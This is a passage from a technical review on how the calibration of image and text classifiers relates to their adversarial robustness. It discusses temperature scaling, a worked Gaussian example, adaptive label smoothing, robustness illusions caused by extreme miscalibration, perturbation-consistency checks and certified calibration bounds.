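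Lu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on attacked images from Tiny ImageNet. They added a penalty for any difference between the evidence for an attacked image and that for the clean original. The table gives average accuracy over 16 datasets, with AutoAttack at 1/255:

| Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Attacked images only | 43.8% | 28.7% |
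| Attacked images, matching probabilities | 45.0% | 29.1% |
| Attacked images, matching evidence | 54.2% | 30.6% |

Training on attacked images provides nearly all the robustness. Matching the evidence also helps, recovering half of the accuracy lost on clean images, but it adds only about two points of accuracy under attack.

The penalty's effect also depends on how well CLIP recognizes the clean images. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower with the penalty than without it on satellite photographs (2.3% versus 11.4%) and on microscope images of tissue (29.5% versus 46.8%). Lu and colleagues attribute these exceptions to CLIP recognizing such images poorly even before an attack, which leaves the penalty little worth preserving.

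## Are well-calibrated classifiers more robust?

Better uncertainty estimates have done little to stop attacks, but they might still be a sign of a robust network. The usual test of such estimates is calibration. Calibration and robustness are correlated in some groups of networks and images, but neither implies the other.

### Changing confidence without moving the boundary

Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling as a repair for poor calibration. The usual way to choose the divisor T is to minimise the average of −log(probability of the correct class) on held-out data. With two classes and a logit gap of 2, the effect is:

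| T | Gap after scaling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 98% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% |

If the classifier classifies 73% of such inputs correctly, T = 2 calibrates it and T = 0.5 makes it badly overconfident. But the decision boundary is the same in all three versions, so an adversarial example for one works against the others.

Qin and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and cut its ECE from 2.49% to 0.80%. The network's robust accuracy must have stayed the same at every perturbation budget. A badly chosen temperature could also ruin the calibration of the most robust network on RobustBench without making it easier to fool.

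### A perfectly calibrated classifier that fails

One might still suspect that perfect calibration requires some robustness. A worked example shows that it does not.

Suppose each input has 10,000 values and belongs to one of two equally common classes. Each value is 0.02 in class A or −0.02 in class B, plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single value matches the class only 50.8% of the time. The sum of the values averages 200 in class A and −200 in class B, with a standard deviation of 100, so choosing the class by the sign of the sum is correct 97.7% of the time, the highest accuracy any rule can achieve.

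By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds in favour of class A is

logit of A − logit of B = 0.04 × (sum of all values)

For a typical member of class A, the log-odds are 8, which corresponds to a confidence of 99.97%. A classifier with these logits is perfectly calibrated because softmax turns them into the true class probabilities.

Now suppose an attacker lowers every value in class A inputs by 0.04 and raises every value in class B inputs by the same amount, which is 1/25 of the noise's standard deviation. Attacked inputs from class A then have the same statistics as clean inputs from class B, and vice versa. Accuracy falls to 2.3% while average confidence stays at 97.7%, so the ECE rises from zero to about 95%.

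An easier problem makes a useful comparison. Here each input has just one value, with a mean of 2 in class A and −2 in class B, and the noise is the same. The best classifier for it has exactly the same distribution of logit gaps:

| | One value, means ±2 | 10,000 values, means ±0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Typical logit gap | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity (ℓ1 size of the gap's gradient) | 4 | 400 |
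| Typical ℓ∞ distance to the boundary | 2 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy after an ℓ∞ change of 0.04 | 97.5% | 2.3% |

Near-ties are equally common in both problems, with 2.8% of inputs having a gap below 1. Label uncertainty is also the same, and there is no model uncertainty because each classifier uses the true distribution of the data rather than one learned from training data. The difference in robustness comes entirely from sensitivity. In the larger problem, the evidence about the class consists of many weak cues, and an attacker can reverse all of them at once, much as in Goodfellow and colleagues' account of linearity. Output uncertainty therefore can't explain why this classifier is fragile, and adjusting its confidence wouldn't make it more robust.

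In the example, changing each value by 0.02 can make the two classes indistinguishable, so no classifier could beat chance under attack. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in common image datasets are much farther apart than the largest changes attacks are usually allowed to make. The example therefore proves that a classifier can be fragile without being miscalibrated, but it does not explain why image classifiers are fragile.

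### Easily attacked images

In real networks, unlike in the Gaussian example, calibration differs between inputs near the boundary and inputs far from it. Qin and colleagues estimated the distance to the boundary for test images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet using the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the prediction. They then sorted each test set into ten equal-sized groups by distance.

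Accuracy and confidence both rose with distance from the boundary, but average confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. In general, the gap was largest for the easily attacked images and the ECE was close to zero for the most distant ones. ImageNet was a partial exception because its group nearest the boundary was fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that a larger training set and less overfitting may explain this.

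They also compared independent training runs of the same network. On all three datasets, the predicted probabilities varied much more from run to run for easily attacked images, which is a sign of model uncertainty.

Part of the calibration pattern follows from how calibration error is calculated. A network that was 99% confident about every image would have its largest calibration error where it made the most mistakes, and mistakes are common near the decision boundary. The analysis also compares images within one network, so it can't show that a better-calibrated network would be harder to attack.

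The correlation did prove useful for improving calibration. Label smoothing is a training method that asks for slightly less than 100% confidence, by spreading a share s of each label evenly over all Z classes:

target for the correct class = 1 − s + s/Z

With ten classes and s = 0.1, the target is 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others. Ordinary label smoothing uses the same s for every image. Qin and colleagues let it depend on how easy the image is to attack:

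1. Attack the training images and sort them into ten groups by distance to the boundary.
2. Sort a held-out validation set in the same way.
3. After each pass through the training data, measure confidence and accuracy in each validation group.
4. Change the target for the matching training group: new target = old target − α · (confidence − accuracy).

The constant α sets how quickly the targets adjust. If confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 points in one group and α is 0.5, the target for that group falls by 5 points. Sorting the training images by confidence instead would not work, because networks become close to 100% confident about nearly all of them.

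The table gives the ECE in per cent. The corrupted images contain noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage. The columns for corrupted images use different networks from the columns for clean images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 | not reported | not reported |
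| Ordinary label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Adaptive smoothing, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the distances were used, and using them roughly halved the ECE on CIFAR-10. The method also reduced variation between training runs. An ensemble of five ordinary networks still did better on corrupted ImageNet, with an ECE of 4.2%.

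These networks were trained only on unaltered images, to improve calibration rather than robustness. The same comparison included confidence-calibrated adversarial training, a defence that trains a network to give low confidence on adversarial examples. Networks trained this way had an ECE of 2.37% on CIFAR-10, barely better than with ordinary training, and 7.95% on CIFAR-100, worse than with ordinary training.

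### Comparing whole networks

If calibration and robustness had a common cause, robust networks should also be well calibrated. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. The robust networks were less confident in their wrong answers on both clean and attacked images. Under PGD attacks, the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

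However, a network can be less confident in its wrong answers and still be worse calibrated. Suppose two networks are both 90% accurate, but one is always 95% confident and the other is always 65% confident. The second is less confident in its mistakes, but its ECE is 25%, compared with 5% for the first. Grabinski and colleagues accept that adversarially trained networks are not always better calibrated on clean data, but they report a much lower average ECE for the robust CIFAR-10 networks, 0.19 compared with 0.67. A network that is right about 95% of the time would have to be extremely underconfident to have an ECE of 0.67, so these figures probably come from a different version of the measure.

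Other measurements suggest that adversarial training can worsen calibration. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) used a version of the ECE with equal numbers of predictions in each bin. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ECE was 3.1% for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 20.7% for an adversarially trained one. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the figures were 3.7% and 9.0%. The robust networks were evidently underconfident, because attacks that raised their confidence without changing the label made them better calibrated. On ImageNet, such an attack with a budget of 2/255 reduced the ECE from 9.0% to 0.9%.

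The largest comparison on ImageNet, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), found no clear relationship between calibration and robustness. It tested 326 published networks and measured robustness as the share of clean accuracy that remained under FGSM and PGD attacks. The rank correlation between robustness and calibration error was not statistically significant. In 11 pairs of networks, adversarial training raised that share from 0.12 to 0.52. The average calibration error also rose slightly, from 0.0056 to 0.0068, but the evidence for that increase is weak.

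Hesse and colleagues' robustness scores may be too high. One recipe without adversarial training scored 0.47, nearly as high as the adversarially trained networks, which suggests that the attacks were weak or were hindered by masked gradients. However, they report that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions.

Calibration and robustness are correlated among some small networks. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) measured the calibration of 117,702 convolutional architectures and, for 6,466 of them, compared it with other researchers' robustness scores. Among the 1,000 most accurate networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD and under Square Attack correlated strongly with ECE. Clean accuracy did too, and may account for much of the link. When the comparison was widened to the 4,000 most accurate networks, most of the correlations disappeared, but the one between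 PGD accuracy and ECE remained high.

Tao and colleagues also found that an architecture's calibration on CIFAR-10 was a poor predictor of its calibration on CIFAR-100, even though the two datasets contain similar photographs. A relationship between robustness and calibration on one dataset may therefore not hold on another.

### Miscalibration that imitates robustness

Extreme miscalibration can make a network look robust by depriving the attacker of useful feedback. Dividing a classifier's logits by 0.05, for example, turns a logit gap of 2 into a gap of 40. An attack that tries small changes to the input might find one that halves the gap to 20. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, both gaps give a probability that rounds to exactly 1, so the change appears to have no effect. An entropy penalty like the one Cubuk and colleagues used pushes a network towards such extreme confidence.

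In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in text classifiers. Attacks on text replace words or characters and often judge each replacement by how much it changes the predicted probability. Extreme confidence can therefore disrupt even attacks that use no gradients. Underconfidence has a similar effect, because a very large temperature brings every two-class prediction close to 50%.

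An attacker can fix this by copying the classifier and dividing the copy's logits by a more suitable temperature. Adversarial examples found on the copy also work against the original, because the two have the same decision boundaries. Raina and colleagues chose the temperature either by calibrating the copy on clean validation data or by searching for the temperature at which the attack succeeded most often.

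The experiment used a transformer that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The TextFooler attack replaces words, and the DeepWordBug attack changes characters. The table shows accuracy under each attack, before and after the attacker calibrated the copy of the model.

| Classifier | Average clean confidence | TextFooler, before | TextFooler, after | DeepWordBug, before | DeepWordBug, after |
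|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 17.8% | – | 20.1% | – |
| Ordinary, made overconfident | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary, made underconfident | 50.00% | 21.0% | 21.9% | 32.2% | 31.5% |
| DDi-AT adversarial training | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 22.9% |

The overconfident version had the same decision boundaries as the ordinary classifier but appeared three times as robust. Calibrating the copy removed nearly all of this apparent gain. Calibration did not help against the underconfident version, but the direct search reduced its accuracy to 17.8% under TextFooler and 22.0% under DeepWordBug.

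The last row shows that researchers can create this illusion by accident. DDi-AT is a published variant of adversarial training, and Raina and colleagues traced its extreme confidence to a step that normalises the gradients during training. Adding that step to ordinary training produced a similar illusion. Examples transferred from the ordinary classifier also lowered DDi-AT's accuracy, but by less than the temperature adjustment did. Raina and colleagues therefore recommend including temperature scaling in every robustness test. Croce and Hein had already exposed the same weakness by rescaling an image classifier's logits.

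Temperature can have a real effect on robustness if it changes the training. Raina and colleagues divided the logits by 200 throughout training, which encourages the network to learn larger logit differences. After the attacker calibrated the classifier, its accuracy was 26.8% under TextFooler and 35.2% under DeepWordBug, compared with 18.8% and 21.1% for a comparison classifier with the same gradient normalisation. Clean accuracy was one percentage point lower. Larger logit gaps alone cannot explain the improvement, because their effect depends on how sensitive the logits are to input changes. Raina and colleagues leave a full explanation to future work.

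### Testing a prediction with small changes

Because a network's confidence can be misleading, another way to judge a prediction is to alter the image slightly and check whether the predicted label changes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested whether such checks reveal anything that confidence does not. They applied six mild changes to each image: a 2° rotation, extra brightness, extra contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines the share of changes that did not alter the label with the average shift in confidence.

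They compared scores by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. On clean images, the average AUROC over 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset was 0.819 for consistency and 0.876 for ordinary confidence. The consistency check also took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

An inequality helps to explain why consistency added so little. Let Δ be the list of changes in the logits when the image changes. If the label changes, then

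logit gap ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂

The proof has two steps:

1. For a rival class to overtake the winner, the winner's fall and the rival's rise must together close the gap. The gap is therefore at most |Δ(winner)| + |Δ(rival)|.
2. For any two numbers, |a| + |b| is at most √2 · √(a² + b²), and including the other classes can only make ‖Δ‖₂ larger.

For example, if the gap is 2, the winner might fall by 1 and the rival rise by 1. Then ‖Δ‖₂ is √2, and the two sides of the inequality are equal.

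Whether a label stays the same thus depends on the gap, which the clean output already contains, and on how far the logits move. Consistency can add information only if the logits move by different amounts for correct and wrong predictions with the same clean output. Among clean images with similar gaps, the size of the movement predicted errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515.

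The result reversed when Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with ten-step PGD. Here AUROC measures how well each score separates clean images from attacked ones:

| Budget | Confidence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 4/255 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

Values below 0.5 mean that the network was more confident on the attacked images than on the clean ones. PGD keeps raising the loss after the image has crossed the decision boundary, so the network assigns very high confidence to the wrong class. Mild blur or compression can undo part of the perturbation and so show how fragile the prediction is. Consistency also detected errors on noisy images better than the logit gap did. But when a detector was trained on other kinds of corruption to combine the scores, including consistency barely improved its results on noisy images.

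An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but fewer of the attacks then change the label. Kalita and Singh added a reward to PGD for predictions that stay stable under the six changes, and tested it on four of the networks at 4/255. With a moderate reward, 70% of attacks still changed the label, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.67. With a strong reward, the AUROC fell to 0.09, but only 6% of attacks changed the label. They tested only this one form of adaptive attack, and a better one might both evade the detector and change the label.

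The inequality also gives a guarantee against the mild changes, using only unlabelled images. Suppose one measures √2 · ‖Δ‖₂ on a set of such images, takes the largest value over the six changes for each image, and sets a threshold that about 95% of these values fall below. A new image passes if its logit gap exceeds the threshold. If the new image comes from the same distribution, the probability that it passes and one of the six changes alters its label is at most 5%. This bound held in all 84 runs. On average, 23% of images passed, and the networks classified 98.9% of these correctly, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The guarantee doesn't extend to adversarial perturbations, which can move the logits much farther.

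### Guarantees for calibration under attack

An attack can severely damage calibration without changing any predicted labels. Emde and colleagues lowered the probability of the correct class as far as possible while keeping every predicted label the same. At a budget of 2/255, this raised the calibration error of the ordinary ImageNet network from 3.7% to 47.2%. Their most damaging attack on the adversarially trained network raised its error from 9.0% to 13.5%. Adversarial training therefore gave considerable protection against the attack, although the adversarially trained network was less well calibrated than the ordinary one before the attack.

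To obtain guarantees, Emde and colleagues use randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Existing theorems give an ℓ2 radius within which this answer cannot change, as well as a lower limit l and an upper limit u on its confidence within that radius. The team combines these limits into a worst case for the whole test set.

The calculation is simple for the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the prediction is right, 0 if it is wrong). The attacker does most damage by making correct predictions as unsure as possible and wrong ones as sure as possible:

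worst Brier score = average of (1 − l)² for correct predictions and u² for wrong ones

Suppose a classifier makes one correct prediction with confidence 0.9 and one wrong prediction with confidence 0.6. An attack can move the first confidence anywhere between 0.7 and 0.95, and the second anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. The clean score is (0.01 + 0.36)/2 = 0.185. The score is worst when the attack lowers the first confidence to 0.7 and raises the second to 0.8, which gives (0.09 + 0.64)/2 = 0.365.

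The worst ECE is harder to find, because changing a prediction's confidence can also move it into another bin. Within a bin, an underconfident correct prediction partly cancels an overconfident wrong one, so the attacker may raise the ECE by separating them. Emde and colleagues treat the choice of bins and confidences as one optimisation problem and solve it approximately. Their solution may fall short of the true maximum, so it is an estimate of the worst case rather than a strict guarantee.

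They also fine-tuned networks on perturbations designed to damage calibration. The table shows the estimated worst ECE on CIFAR-10 for the best networks of each kind.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Worst ECE, adversarial training | Worst ECE, best calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.2 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.5 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.0 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

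These calibration errors cover only predictions whose labels provably cannot change. A network can therefore be robust in the usual sense even though an attacker might control its confidence almost freely. The new training helped at the larger radii on CIFAR-10 but made little difference on ImageNet.

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a cheaper method for medical images that needs no special training. For each confidence bin, they limit the calibration error under attack to the sum of three terms:

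clean calibration error + √(ln(2/α) / 2m) + L · R

The middle term allows for sampling error, where m is the number of images in the bin and α is the accepted risk of error. With α = 0.05 and m = 200, this term is about 0.10. In the last term, R is the attack radius and L is the largest gradient of the confidence among the images in the bin.

The method estimates a limit rather than proving one, because L comes from the gradient at each original image, and the gradient may be larger elsewhere within the radius. The sampling term also does not cover a fall in accuracy caused by the attack, so the limit can fail if many labels in a bin change. In tests on eight medical datasets with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the limit held for 90–99% of bins, compared with less than half for simpler methods. It was often loose, typically differing from the measured error by 0.3 to 0.5. It also held less often on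 three organ datasets whose test images differ from the training images, which the method's assumptions exclude. Fillioux and colleagues call the work an exploratory first step.

### When calibration changes the decision

Temperature scaling cannot change a predicted class, but some other calibration methods can. Platt scaling, for example, turns a two-class model's probability p into

1 / (1 + exp(A · p + B))

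with A and B fitted to held-out data. The calibrated probability crosses 50% where p = −B/A, which need not be 0.5. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, and the related beta calibration can also shift this point.

In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) argues that such shifts can make decisions less stable. The study concerns credit-risk models that perform almost equally well but disagree about some applicants. For example, two models might put an applicant's risk of default at 0.53 and 0.55, so both predict default. If calibrating each model separately changes these figures to 0.48 and 0.51, only the second model still predicts default.

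Cavus trained up to 20 models on each of nine datasets and calibrated every model with all three methods. On five datasets where the original models were poorly calibrated, calibration reduced both the ECE and the disagreement between models. On two small datasets where the original models were well calibrated, both increased. These datasets had 1,319 and 1,000 records, which left about 264 and 200 for fitting the calibration. Cavus suggests that flexible methods such as isotonic regression fit the noise in samples this small.

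The evidence for harm is weak because it comes from only two of the nine datasets, and a test set of about 200 records spread over ten bins gives only a rough estimate of the ECE. Cavus also calls the effect a security weakness, because a lender could choose whichever calibration method gives a particular applicant the desired result. That manipulation changes the model rather than the input. For attacks on the input, a shifted threshold moves the decision boundary to another level of the same score, where inputs may be more or less densely packed, but it does not change how quickly the score changes with the input.
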